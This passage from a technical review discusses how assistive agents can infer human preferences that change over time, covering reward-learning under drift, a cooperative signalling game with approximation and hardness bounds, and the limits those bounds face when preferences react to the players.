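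The plan stays the same from the first block to the last, so a correction of this kind isn't a goal switch, and everything the player did earlier is still good evidence. If the player decided halfway through to have a lower roof, much of that evidence would become misleading. The network takes the whole history as input and could perhaps learn to discount the misleading evidence, but only if its training included such changes. Switching the plan in the middle of some episodes would be a simple way to test this.

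Work on learning rewards has dealt with drift more directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses an algorithm that infers a reward function from other agents' behaviour while that function jumps at random times. The algorithm has no model of the jumps, but it can track them because each new observation has the same influence on the estimate when it arrives, rather than less than the one before. Old evidence therefore fades, much as in a leaky filter. But the algorithm only observes, so it doesn't have to choose how to help while its estimate is out of date.

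Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which the human's preference can change every round. In each round, the human sees the current preference and takes one action, the assistant responds with one action, and both see the reward. They give efficient learning methods for both players. With these methods, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

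This works because the human signals afresh in every round and the two players gradually settle on what each signal means. The assistant never has to weigh old evidence about a preference against new evidence, which is the main difficulty when someone turns from the cup to the plate mid-reach. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a single preference as an open problem. To keep up with the human's changing strategy, their assistant can use the Fixed-Share algorithm to shift a small part of its confidence to the alternatives after every round, as a switching filter does with Δ.

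The guarantee also requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If preferences can react to what the players do, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the players learn. In a game with four preferences and only three signals, where a perfect round earns one point, the shortfall is at least a quarter of a point per round. The proof uses an opponent who always picks the preference that is worst for the players, and a user influenced by the robot does not behave this way. Nikolaidis and colleagues could plan around their users because adaptability made their reactions predictable. Their model was also small, with two goals and 520 states.
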